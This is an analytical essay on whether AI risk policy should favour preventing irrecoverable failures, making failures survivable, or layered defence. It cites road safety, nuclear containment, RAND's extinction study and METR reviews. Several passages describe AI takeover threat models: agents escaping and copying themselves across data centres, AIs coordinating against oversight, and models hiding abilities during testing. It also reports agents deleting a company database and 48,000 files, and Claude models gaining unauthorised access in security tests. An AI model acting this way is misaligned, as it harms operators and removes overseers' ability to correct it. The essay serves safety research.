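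In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan add that restricting access relies on a single chokepoint. Nuclear non-proliferation was at least partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but AI has no equivalent. They put the gap between the most advanced and publicly available capabilities at a few months at most, and a single advance that made training cheaper could close it. A country that had relied on restriction would then have few other defences, whereas resilience spreads defences across society.

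A delay of a few months can still be valuable if people use the time. Early warning is very useful to a browser company that repairs flaws within days, but it does little for a hospital that replaces its equipment once a decade. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time. They object to making delay the main defence, because sustaining it would require increasingly intrusive controls on research and publication.

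The best precedent offered for making AI failures survivable is software that searches automatically for security flaws. Such tools have outperformed unaided humans for years and anyone can download them, yet they came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. The transition to an internet full of self-spreading malware was rougher, because attackers had the advantage for a while and 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

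Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that governments have done little of what they recommend, calling the policy record on resilience "underwhelming". The 2025 essay repeats the long-standing complaint that governments massively underinvest in protection against pandemics and other threats to civilisation. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, while a president can restrict a company with one order. An imperfect restriction that a government enforces may therefore protect people better than stronger defences that it never funds.

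Bernardi and colleagues argue for a similar position from the falling cost of AI. Training GPT-3, an early large language model, cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As more organisations can afford a capability, there are fewer points at which access to it can be controlled. Bernardi and colleagues therefore ask what society can do once a capability has already spread, and sort the answers into avoidance, defence and remedy.

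Avoiding a terrorist attack that uses AI against a power grid could mean making international agreements to catch and prosecute terrorists, and defending against one could mean using AI to find and repair the grid's weaknesses. Remedies would include backup generators in hospitals, rehearsals for restarting the grid and compensation for victims. As with the stolen arms secrets, only the remedies reduce the harm from a successful attack.

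The scheme also includes a cycle in which society identifies a risk, chooses a response, puts it into practice and measures the result. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to keep doing this. They warn that AI may create problems faster than institutions can complete the cycle, and that some damage could become irreversible in the meantime. Society took decades to act on smoking even after people widely understood the harm.

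### Roads built for drivers who make mistakes

Supporters of survivability often point to road safety. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* notes that road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. It credits seatbelts, airbags and crumple zones, which make crashes less deadly, but also speed limits and campaigns against drink-driving, which partly make crashes rarer. The fall in deaths alone therefore does not show which approach worked.

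Sweden's road safety policy is a better test of making failures survivable. Its parliament adopted Vision Zero in 1997, a year in which 541 people died on Swedish roads. The policy accepts that drivers will keep making mistakes and requires designers to keep those mistakes from killing anyone. Planners start from the impact a human body can survive and work back to the speed a road should allow. Where cars mix with pedestrians, that speed is about 30 kilometres an hour. A car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so a car at 30 carries 36% of the energy it would have at 50.

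Deaths fell from 591 in 2000 to 266 in 2010, while the number of injury crashes the police recorded hardly changed, at about 16,000 a year. Deaths per thousand injury crashes therefore dropped from about 37 to about 16, and nearly all of the improvement came from lower severity. However, the police miss many minor crashes, so the true number of crashes may have changed more than the records suggest.

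Vision Zero does not account for the whole decline, because cars became safer nearly everywhere and road deaths across the European Union fell by about 43% between 2001 and 2010. The clearest evidence for the Swedish approach comes from rural roads where engineers ran steel cables down the middle. The cables do not keep drivers awake, but a driver who drifts across the road now hits a cable instead of an oncoming lorry. Deaths on these roads fell by roughly three-quarters, even though drivers hit the cables often.

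### Reactors inside strong buildings

Reactor containment follows the same principle. The reactor at Three Mile Island stood inside a thick concrete building designed to hold in radioactive material if the core melted. A meltdown put the reactor permanently out of use, but little of the most dangerous material escaped. US regulators put the average dose to the two million people living nearby at about one millirem, less than that from a chest X-ray, and most later studies found no cancers attributable to the accident.

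The Chernobyl reactor, which exploded in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, had no comparable building around it. It released roughly three million times as much radioactive iodine as Three Mile Island. Acute radiation sickness killed 28 workers and firefighters within months. By 2005, doctors had diagnosed more than 6,000 thyroid cancers in people exposed as children or teenagers, and the accident probably caused a large share of them. Estimates of eventual deaths from all cancers run into the thousands and remain disputed.

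The difference in releases overstates what containment achieved, because the accidents were not alike. At Three Mile Island the nuclear reaction had already stopped, and leftover heat melted the core over several hours. Water inside the plant also trapped much of the iodine. At Chernobyl a sudden surge of power blew the reactor apart, and nobody knows whether Three Mile Island's containment building would have withstood that. Perrow adds that Three Mile Island came close to a breach, which might have happened if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what was wrong. In 2011 the containments at Fukushima in Japan leaked after a tsunami cut power to the cooling systems.

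The two industries show that designers can make failures much less severe without making them much rarer. They also show that the protection has to be in place before a failure, as the containment building was before the core began to melt.

### Barriers that something is trying to get past

The main objection to these precedents is that cars and reactors have known physical limits and do not adapt to the barriers around them or look for weak spots in them. An engineer can calculate the energy of a lorry at full speed and choose a cable strong enough to stop it. A reactor core holds a known quantity of fuel, which cools on a known schedule.

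This greatly affects how well an imperfect barrier works. Suppose a cable has gaps along 1% of its length. A car that drifts at random has a 1% chance of going through. An attacker who can test 500 random points has a 99% chance of finding a gap, and one who can see the gaps needs only one attempt. Similarly, a cap on damage that holds in 99 failures out of 100 cuts fatal failures a hundredfold only if whatever it restrains does not seek out its weak points.

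This objection mostly doesn't apply to ordinary AI accidents. An agent that misreads an instruction and deletes a database isn't also trying to delete the backup, so offsite copies and narrow permissions can work much as the Swedish cables do. The argument for survivability is strongest for accidents like these, and most of Jackson's proposals suit them.

Misuse is a harder case, because criminals look for gaps. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that defenders adapt too, as they have against email fraud for decades. Someone who wants to release a pathogen also still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, however much a model explains. This is a reasonable answer for well-defended targets and for attacks with many difficult steps. It is weaker for the schools, hospitals and small government agencies that Kapoor and Narayanan themselves describe as under-defended, and weaker still for a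 pathogen that spreads on its own after one successful release.

The case for making failures survivable is weak for AI that resists correction. Jackson deliberately sets extreme outcomes aside. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment (an advanced AI acting against its users' or developers' intent, with disastrous results) a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero and further research could settle the matter. They expect organisations to require that a system work reliably on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. Current practice gives some reason to doubt this. In a 2026 Deloitte survey that Jackson cites, only one in five companies already using AI said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The agent at PocketOS was able to delete the whole company database.

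Some measures that help against misuse could make a hostile AI more dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that releasing models openly, so that defenders everywhere can use them, might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend releasing models cautiously and being ready to change course. But a government that did change course could stop only future releases, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

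Bernardi and colleagues propose a remedy for loss of control in which government agencies remove harmful AI decision-makers from critical roles, much as competition authorities break up corporate arrangements that hurt consumers. This works only if the agencies still have the power to act, so it would come too late if the first loss of control cannot be reversed, as supporters of prevention argue. Secure networks and power grids could still make a hostile system less likely to take control, though this would be a form of prevention.

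## The case for preventing the first irrecoverable failure

Supporters of prevention argue that the first failure of a sufficiently powerful AI could be irrecoverable. Their case depends on whether such a failure is possible and how much warning people would get from experience with weaker systems.

### When the means of repair fails too

NASA built the Viking 1 lander to accept software by radio because no technician could ever reach it, but a faulty update cut off that channel. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, published in May 2026, Yudkowsky argues that a channel for correcting mistakes does not change the underlying problem that the machine is out of reach. He compares the channel to an aircraft's wings, which hold up its weight but do not remove it.

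AI developers can correct a failure by retraining the model, restricting it or switching it off, as long as the failure leaves them able to do so. If a model copied itself to computers that its developer did not control, retraining the original would not change the copies.

The essay's second case is about the limits of testing. In 1993, NASA lost contact with Mars Observer, an $813 million probe, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes during eleven months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers understood the chemistry and had flown earlier probes, but no test on Earth could fully reproduce the journey.

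France's Maginot Line failed against an opponent who could choose where to attack. France began building the fortifications in 1929, using the lessons of the First World War. Its generals left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they thought an army would take at least three days to get through, and probably a week, which would give them time to bring up troops. Germany attacked through the Ardennes in May 1940, and France fell before it could use what it had just learned.

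Each of these failures was final only for a particular project or government. NASA flew copies of Mars Observer's instruments on later spacecraft, and Allied armies drove the Germans out of France in 1944. In both cases, people who survived the failure carried out the recovery. To apply the argument to superintelligence, Yudkowsky must also claim that a failure could leave no survivors.

### From space probes to superintelligence

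That step requires four premises. The first is that developers will build an AI, or a group of AIs, able to disempower humanity. The second is that the AI will try to do so because its developers failed to give it the goals they intended. The third is that tests on weaker systems will not reveal the problem in time. The fourth is that nobody will be able to stop the attempt once it starts, or reverse the result.

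Someone can seriously doubt each of the argument's four premises and still think prevention deserves a great deal of effort. If they give each premise a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, they should put the chance of a terminal failure at about 6%. At 70% each, it is 24%.

The premise about testing is the most disputed. Yudkowsky argues that a weak AI that reasons well will know it cannot win, so its good behaviour is poor evidence of what it would do if it could win. Similarly, lending someone ten dollars does not show whether they can be trusted with a billion.

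The philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that some attempts allow no second try, but argues that this alone is no cause for alarm. Anyone who sips from a new bottle of water has only one chance to be right that it's safe, and hardly anyone worries. People have also got difficult things right the first time, including the Moon landing, by practising in realistic enough conditions. On this view, the danger depends on how closely safe tests can resemble the dangerous situation.

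*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reviews a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Kraus doubts there will be a sharp divide between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first ones strong enough to be fatal. Without one, each generation could help make the next safer. Kraus also thinks near-future systems might contribute to alignment research, the work of giving AI the goals its developers intend, before they become dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to discover the right techniques on its own would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people could not tell which of its proposals were correct.

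An AI's chance of winning can pass 50% through a long series of small steps, so gradual progress does not remove the threshold. It does make tests just below the threshold more informative. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay describes the dispute as quantitative, over how much of what people learn from weaker systems will still apply to stronger ones. We cannot estimate that amount for AI from the examples of space probes and fortifications.

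### Ruin and the vulnerable world

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis averages good outcomes against bad ones, which can mislead when one possible outcome is ruin. Suppose a gambler repeatedly stakes everything on a bet that triples the money half the time and loses it all the other half. After ten rounds, the average result is about 58 times the starting sum, but only one gambler in 1,024 can expect to have any money left, and that one has 59,049 times the starting sum. In a 2014 paper on the precautionary principle, Taleb and four co-authors argued that benefits cannot offset a risk of harm that would be both irreversible and global, and that people who want to take such a risk should have to show that it is safe. The paper reserved this rule for harm that can spread everywhere and recommended ordinary risk management for harm that stays local.

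The ruin argument shifts the burden of proof to AI developers. But it does not show that a given system could cause ruin, and it offers no clear guidance when refusing a technology also risks ruin. In one such case in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a halt leaves society exposed indefinitely to dangerous technologies it already has.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis describes another route to disaster, which doesn't require an AI with goals of its own. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, quotes Bostrom's definition, which says that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, no one can reliably make states cooperate,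 and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom imagines a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. If ten million people had the means to destroy civilisation, and each had a one-in-a-billion chance of using it in a given year, the yearly risk would be about 1%.

The hypothesis supports prevention less than it appears to. Bostrom counts the death of 15% of the world's population as devastation, but a society might recover from that. Nielsen adds that circumstances, as well as the laws of physics, determine whether what he calls "recipes for ruin" exist. For example, whether a molecule can start a pandemic depends partly on how well people's immune systems respond to it, so better vaccines could remove a vulnerability without keeping anyone from learning the recipe. Nielsen also describes a rival "friendly world hypothesis", under which such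 capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear. He regards the two hypotheses as ends of a continuum, and nobody knows where our world lies on it.

### Four ways AIs could disempower humanity

Carlsmith distinguishes four situations in which AIs could disempower humanity. One AI might be able to do it alone, or several might be able to do it by coordinating. In the other two, many AIs seek power without coordinating and together overwhelm human control, either quickly or over a long period.

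When AIs act separately, the outcome depends on whether people can recover from one failure before the next. Suppose one agent escapes from its developer and copies itself across data centres in one country, and another later does the same elsewhere. If the escapes are six months apart, people may have shut down the first agent before the second escapes, but if they are only a few days apart, people have to deal with both at once.

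Slow recovery can bring an irrecoverable failure much sooner. Suppose four agents a year escape at random times, and society can cope with two at large but not three. If shutting one down takes a week on average, with some variation, three will first be at large together after about 95 years. The wait falls to seven and a half years if shutting one down takes a month, and to 15 months if it takes six months.

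Real escapes might cluster in time. Carlsmith notes that a war or natural disaster could give many AIs a reason to seize power at the same moment, and that one AI's attempt could encourage others to join in. A fault shared by many systems could have the same effect.

Carlsmith answers the argument from a single fatal try by saying that society can aim never to let any one AI become able to take over. This means spreading power widely and continually improving defences, so that the rest of the world stays strong relative to each system. Survival would then no longer depend on one AI's goals.

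But defenders may need AIs too. Stopping a superintelligent hacker might require superintelligent guards, and the hacker and guards together might be able to do what none of them could do alone. Carlsmith expects that some group of AIs will probably reach this position eventually if development continues unabated. Defensive tools that are not agents could help delay it, as could cutting off the private channels through which AIs might coordinate. Yudkowsky doubts that AIs can be used to restrain one another. He expects superintelligent systems to strike a bargain among themselves that gives them no reason to spare people.

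### Could an AI kill everyone?

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate heating of the climate. For each, the researchers worked out what killing everyone would physically require, and whether an AI could do this despite human efforts to survive. They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat.

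Michael Vermeer, the study's first author, explains the reasoning in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter, because humans are so numerous and widely dispersed. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave about 800,000 people, and an AI would need some way to find and kill them. Heating the climate looked more feasible, since some industrial gases trap thousands of times as much heat as carbon dioxide and persist for a very long time. But an AI would still have to get them produced on an enormous scale without anyone stopping it.

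RAND researchers could not rule out an AI causing human extinction with a pathogen or by heating the climate. They concluded that the AI would need the goal of causing extinction, control over the physical systems involved, the ability to enlist or deceive people for long enough, and a way to keep running after humans were gone. All this would take time, which would give people chances to notice and respond. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens* (2025) reports the overall finding that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own but could do considerable damage if people gave it access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

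The study is good evidence against a quick or accidental extinction, but much weaker evidence against terminal failure in general, which also includes the permanent loss of human control. To take control, an AI would only have to stop people from organising effective resistance. It would not need to hunt down every isolated community, and it could keep some people alive to run its power stations.

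Supporters of prevention can also object that a superintelligence might use methods that no RAND researcher could describe. This is possible, but no study could disprove it, so the objection should not count as evidence that such methods exist. Kraus makes the related point that intelligence is not the same as power. Secure biology laboratories, better protection for models' weights (the numbers that determine their behaviour) and constant monitoring would all hinder even an AI cleverer than the people who built these defences.

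### Why surviving so far proves little

The evidence suggests that today's AI systems pose a low risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the AI company's models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, partly because experience with its earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment in the newer ones unlikely. Yudkowsky distrusts this kind of inference, and Anthropic itself lists among the limitations that the relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

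Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, which evaluates advanced AI. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly lightweight and relied solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

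Limited capability protects people only until someone builds a more capable model, which may not take long if AI speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more non-public data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. The review also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

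A record of survived failures is therefore weak evidence about stronger systems. Suppose future powerful AIs have a 50% chance of attempting a takeover under one theory and a 0.1% chance under another. If, under both theories, present systems are too weak to succeed, then both predict that society would have survived every failure so far, and a hundred survived failures give no reason to prefer either. The earlier calculation, in which a century of survival put a rough upper limit on the terminal share, worked only because it assumed that every failure had the same chance of being terminal.

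How a model behaves during a failure can be more informative than the fact that everyone survived. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The incidents are useful evidence of how models act when told they are in a simulation, but poor evidence of what a much stronger model would do if it knew it could win.

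The record is also incomplete. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. It found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, while assembling transcripts for METR. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe. An AI company can miss a failure in its own records even when the model is not known to have hidden anything.

A count of survivors cannot measure whether people can learn enough from small failures to control stronger systems, because that depends on what carries over from one generation of AI to the next.

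### What prevention would cost

If a single forbidden AI system would cause a terminal failure, prevention has to work every time. Suppose one group a year tries to build one. A regime that stops 99% of attempts still leaves a 1% yearly risk, which compounds to about 63% over a century. With ten attempts a year, the regime could miss no more than about one in 20,000 to keep the century's risk at 5%.

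The case for prevention is therefore strongest when the dangerous period is short, for instance if it lasts only until researchers learn how to align superintelligence. It is weakest when the danger is permanent, because governments would have to keep enforcement nearly perfect through wars, recessions and changes of leadership. A ban that lasted thirty years and then collapsed could still be worth having, but only if people used the time to make the technology safer or society harder to destroy.

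Enforcement would be intrusive. As Kraus describes it, Yudkowsky and Soares propose an international treaty to monitor most of the world's high-performance AI chips and shut down any research that could lead to superintelligence. If better methods let developers achieve the same results with fewer chips, inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller installations. Countries would also have to agree on how to respond to a government that refused to join, and an attack on its data centres could start a war.

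If the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, prevention could require even more. To leave Bostrom's semi-anarchic condition through policing alone, states would need surveillance good enough to make it virtually impossible for any small group to carry out a forbidden act. A government with that power might be very hard to remove if it turned abusive. Nielsen takes the hypothesis seriously but wants a response that preserves most of the benefits of liberal institutions and open science. One idea is to tax AI companies for the harm their products cause, so that markets favour protective technologies over dangerous ones. A tax would be much less intrusive than universal surveillance, but it could not stop someone willing to destroy civilisation regardless of the expense.

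Prevention also means giving up benefits. Bostrom's heart patient may die while waiting for an operation that would have succeeded, and a long ban on superintelligence could similarly delay medical advances that would have saved lives. Supporters of prevention can accept this and still favour a ban, since humanity can build the technology later if it survives.

### Evidence that would change minds

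Supporters of prevention would have reason to relax if developers repeatedly used tests on weaker models to predict the behavior of much stronger ones, and the predictions held even when the stronger models believed nobody was watching. Reliable methods for reading a model's goals from its internal workings would also help. So would a real escape in which defenders removed every copy of a capable model within days despite its efforts to survive. Another year without a catastrophe should reassure them very little.

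Supporters of survivability should worry more if a model turned out to have dangerous abilities that it had hidden during testing, or if failures began to disable the tools for correcting them, as the software update did on Viking 1. RAND's four requirements offer further warning signs. An AI that depends on people to maintain its power supply has a strong reason to keep at least some of them alive and cooperative, and that reason would weaken as robots took over the maintenance.

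## The case for spreading effort across prevention, response and recovery

Supporters of a mixed strategy favor working on both preventing AI failures and surviving them. A catastrophe has to pass through several stages before it becomes terminal, and people may be able to stop it at any of them.

### Three chances to stop a catastrophe

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide the path to extinction into three stages. A catastrophe has to start, then reach global scale, and then reach everyone, either by killing them or by leaving the survivors unable to last. Prevention works against the first stage and response against the second. They call protection at the third stage resilience, by which they mean humanity's ability to recover from a global catastrophe. The probability that a particular risk causes extinction within a given period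 is then

p = c × g × e

where c is the probability that the risk causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that the catastrophe becomes global once it has started, and e is the probability that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. In the survival formula, the frequency λ did roughly the job of c, and the terminal share q did the job of g × e.

Suppose c is 20%, g is 50% and e is 10%, so the risk of extinction is 1%. Halving any one of the three, whatever its size, halves the risk to 0.5%.

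| Change | Chance of any catastrophe | Chance of a global catastrophe | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10% | 1% |
| Halve c | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Halve g | 20% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Halve e | 20% | 10% | 0.5% |

The effect of a five-point cut depends on which probability it reduces. Taking five percentage points off c lowers the risk of extinction to 0.75%, and taking them off g lowers it only to 0.9%, but taking them off e halves it. A government that wants to avoid extinction should therefore spend its next billion where it buys the largest proportional cut in any of the three.

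This rule can exclude a layer from funding. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, the damage will almost certainly be global, so g is close to 100% and very hard to lower. Instead of trying to lower it, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would put the money into deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies.

The case for funding all three layers rests on diminishing returns. Suppose the first halving of c costs $1 billion, the first halving of g costs $3 billion and the first halving of e costs $5 billion, and each further halving of a term costs twice as much as the one before. A government with $3 billion should spend it all on prevention, which buys two halvings and cuts the risk to a quarter. With $15 billion, it could buy four halvings of c, which would cut the risk 16-fold, or three of c and one each of g and e, which would cut it 32-fold. With less than $15 billion, it would have no reason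 to fund recovery. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say that defence in depth, or funding every layer, tends to be best only when the total budget is fairly large.

The rule compares layers of protection against one risk and does not show how to divide money between risks. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (Howes, 2020) extends the model to several risks, each with its own layers. If one risk has a 1% chance of causing extinction and another has a 0.1% chance, halving a term for the first reduces the risk of extinction ten times as much as halving a term for the second. Some conditions affect every layer of protection against every risk. A regional war, for example, can damage the international cooperation that prevention, response and recovery all depend on. If peace lowered c, g and e by a tenth each, the risk of extinction would fall by 27%.

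### What the rule recommends for AI

Founders Pledge's *Building global resilience to AI risks* applies the three layers to AI. Prevention means keeping anyone from deploying a dangerous system, response means keeping such a system from gaining widespread power once deployed, and resilience means keeping a global catastrophe from destroying humanity's long-term potential. Founders Pledge, which funds work on catastrophic risks, argues that most of the money goes to prevention and that progress on resilience is probably easier. With diminishing returns, a neglected layer is a sensible place to look for cheap ways to halve the risk, though a measure can also be neglected because it doesn't work.

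Most of its proposals would raise what it calls the takeover threshold, the level of capability an AI would need to disempower humanity. They include developing faster ways to disconnect AI systems, training officials to resist bribery and blackmail, and perhaps guaranteeing misaligned AIs some resources so that they have less to gain from a takeover. These measures would help stop a takeover from succeeding but would do little for people after a successful one. In the model they mostly lower g, so a budget that listed them under resilience could leave almost no funding for the last layer.

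For takeover by a very capable AI, the rule may lead to much the same conclusion that supporters of prevention reach. In Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' classification, an AI that unexpectedly learns very fast can go from small effects to global ones in a few large steps, which leaves few chances to respond. It could also anticipate the survivors' plans. If g and e are both close to 100% and hard to lower, nearly all the money should go to lowering c. For deleted company databases, the same rule supports spending on offsite backups, which can cut the chance of permanent loss many times over for a small annual fee.

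### Society as a further layer

Bengio and colleagues argue for a layer of protection outside the AI companies, because developers' safeguards can fail and some harms emerge only when AI systems interact with institutions and with one another, which no single developer controls. The *International AI Safety Report* sorts resilience measures by whether they help society resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it or adapt afterwards. A hospital facing AI-assisted cyberattacks, for example, could require a second proof of identity at login, divide its network so that staff can isolate infected machines, restore its records from offline backups, and report the attack so that others can learn from it.

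The evidence for this layer is thin. Bengio and colleagues describe current efforts as "uneven and largely untested", and many of their examples come from disasters that did not involve AI. Procedures for responding to cyberattacks are relatively mature, while tools for detecting AI-generated content are still at an early stage.

Funding is also small relative to the problem, partly because most of the benefit goes to people other than the funder. The UK AI Security Institute's grants for safeguarding societal systems total at most £4 million, while private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but that money is meant to support other causes as well as AI resilience.

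The proportional rule is hard to apply because it requires an estimate of how far each measure lowers c, g or e, and the evidence for such estimates is lacking. Researchers have started with the easier problem of measuring preparedness. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes indicators of how well a society could cope with shocks from advanced AI. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) adapts them to measure what individual companies contribute, partly to stop societal resilience from becoming an "empty buzzword". Researchers can use such indicators to compare how prepared countries are, but not yet to estimate whether another £10 million would cut the risk by 1% or by half.

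### Layers that affect one another

The three terms can be multiplied even if the layers are not independent, as Sienicki and Sienicki note of a similar formula. The term g is already the chance that response fails once prevention has failed. But testing each layer separately and multiplying the results can understate the risk. Suppose three security barriers each stop 90% of attackers when tested alone. Multiplying their failure rates implies that one of 1,000 attackers will get past all three. But if the 100 who beat the first barrier are skilled enough to beat the others, all 100 will get through.

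This problem is worst when the threat is intelligent. OscarD (2025), in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, argues that no number of consumer-grade firewalls and antivirus programs would stop a government's hackers who knew of flaws nobody else had found, and that one very secure layer would be better. A commenter compares such weak layers to six children standing in front of a tank. Ordinary safeguards might be just as ineffective against a superintelligent AI, particularly if they are open to common-cause failure. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines that possibility by comparing seven alignment techniques on seven ways they might fail.

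Extra layers can also make a system harder to understand and give attackers more connections to exploit. OscarD would much rather have one strong argument that a superintelligence is aligned, which people can check step by step, than several vaguer ones, but accepts that such an argument is hard to find and might contain an unnoticed flaw.

Some measures strengthen two layers. Gruetzemacher recommends preparing society for the harm that an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure would cause. This would reduce the damage and could also make leaders more willing to order a shutdown while it could still work.

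Other measures strengthen one layer at the expense of another. Travel restrictions in a pandemic can slow the spread of a disease but delay research on a treatment. AI tools that find software flaws help defenders repair them but may also help attackers find them, so money spent on response could raise c. Recovery measures can also conflict with each other. *No Place to Hide?* compares how well different places would withstand global catastrophes and finds that isolation and self-sufficiency often help. But these qualities can conflict with other helpful ones, and even Australia, which shows resilience to the widest range of disasters, would need trade and international cooperation.

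One catastrophe can also weaken the defences against the next. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, two planes collided on a runway in Tenerife. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted flights there, and the congestion kept planes from using the separate routes for taxiing and take-off that normally protected them from collisions.

There are two reasons to favour the earlier layers more than the product alone suggests. *Extinction of the human species* argues that a civilisation that avoids or copes well with lesser catastrophes will have more resources and better coordination for facing a threat of extinction. The more basic reason is that catastrophes are terrible even when humanity survives them. In the table, halving c or e has the same effect on extinction, but only halving c also prevents half of all catastrophes. A government that cares about survivable catastrophes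 as well as extinction should therefore choose prevention when the two options cost the same.

### When a worse recovery rate means less danger

The share of catastrophes from which society could recover can be a misleading measure of a mixed strategy. Prevention that mostly removes recoverable cases lowers that share, as in the earlier example of better testing, and Sienicki and Sienicki note that this can happen even while the overall risk falls.

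Suppose the chance of a recoverable catastrophe over some period is 8% and the chance of a terminal one is 2%, so 80% of the 10% total risk is recoverable. A prevention programme then cuts the recoverable risk to 2% and the terminal risk to 1.5%. The total falls to 3.5%, of which only 57% is recoverable. An auditor who looked only at that percentage would conclude that recovery had got worse, even though the recovery arrangements had not changed and the terminal risk had fallen by a quarter.

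It is also easy to overestimate the benefit of prevention by applying the product rule and assuming that the other terms stay the same. The programme cut the chance of a catastrophe by 65%, which on that assumption would cut the terminal risk by 65% too, to 0.7%. The risk fell only to 1.5%, because the catastrophes that remained were harder to survive.

To avoid both mistakes, governments should estimate the recoverable and terminal risks separately and compare each with its earlier level. They can test recovery on a fixed set of cases, for example by checking each year how long a hospital takes to restore its records after the same simulated attack.

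### When mixing changes the advice

A mixed strategy differs from both alternatives when the budget is large and every layer can still be improved cheaply. In that case, someone who mainly fears a takeover should still pay for offline backups and rehearsed shutdowns if halving c again would cost far more. If no recovery plan would work against the most dangerous systems, even someone who expects ordinary accidents to keep happening should pay to prevent those systems from being built.

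Being unsure which side is right does not justify an even split of effort. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI failures can be irrecoverable, in which case the risk of extinction is 4%, and a 50% chance that recovery generally works, in which case it is 1%. The average risk is 2.5%. A recovery programme that halves the risk only in the second case lowers the average to 2.25%, a cut of 10%. A prevention programme that removes a fifth of the risk in both cases lowers it to 2%, a cut of 20%. Prevention does better here because most of the risk comes from the case where recovery fails. Recovery would do better if prevention removed less than a tenth of the risk, which could happen if a ban were very hard to enforce.

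Spreading effort across prevention, response and recovery doesn't remove the need to choose between them when money is short. A small charity that can hire one researcher may achieve more by having that person learn one problem thoroughly than by dividing their week between three. Even with a large budget, a call to fund all three needs to say how much each should get, because a government could follow it by spending 95% on prevention or 95% on recovery. OscarD also worries that aligning superintelligence may look so hard that researchers turn to smaller defensive layers and never really attempt the main problem.

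A government can fund both prevention and recovery, but it cannot split every decision between them. For example, it has to decide whether to let a developer publish a powerful model's weights, and nobody can undo the release.

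## Can the damage from a failing AI agent be confined?

Companies can already cap much of the damage an AI agent does by mistake to their own systems. Caps work less well on data that leaves the company, and nobody has shown that they hold against a highly capable agent trying to get past them.

### Limits on what an agent can reach and do

A car-rental firm might use an agent to correct errors in its booking records. The agent needs a credential, a digital key that determines what its holder may do. If the key opens only the bookings, a mistake can damage them but not the payroll. Railway, the cloud provider in the PocketOS case, offers keys with different levels of access. According to Abdelwahab, the broadest opens everything in a customer's account and the narrowest opens one environment within one project. Some keys also expire quickly, so an agent that finds an old one on a laptop can't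 use it. Narrow keys slow the work, because an agent must stop when a task is outside its permissions and wait for a person to grant more. People who tire of waiting tend to give agents broad keys instead.

An isolated environment is a separate copy of a system where an agent can work without touching the original. Programmers usually keep a "staging" copy for trying out changes and a "production" system that serves customers. Customers' bookings survive anything the agent ruins in staging, as long as no access key or network connection links the two systems. The firm has to pay for the duplicate, and a copy full of invented customers never reproduces every oddity of the real ones, so some mistakes appear only after a change goes live.

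Rate limits restrict how much an agent can do before someone notices. An agent limited to r actions a minute and stopped after t minutes can take at most r × t actions. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that an agent in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. A limit of 20 deletions a minute would have held the loss to about 33 files in that time, and deleting all 48,000 would have taken 40 hours. But the agent could still have deleted every file if it had run unwatched over a long weekend, and the limit would also make a legitimate deletion of that many files take 40 hours.

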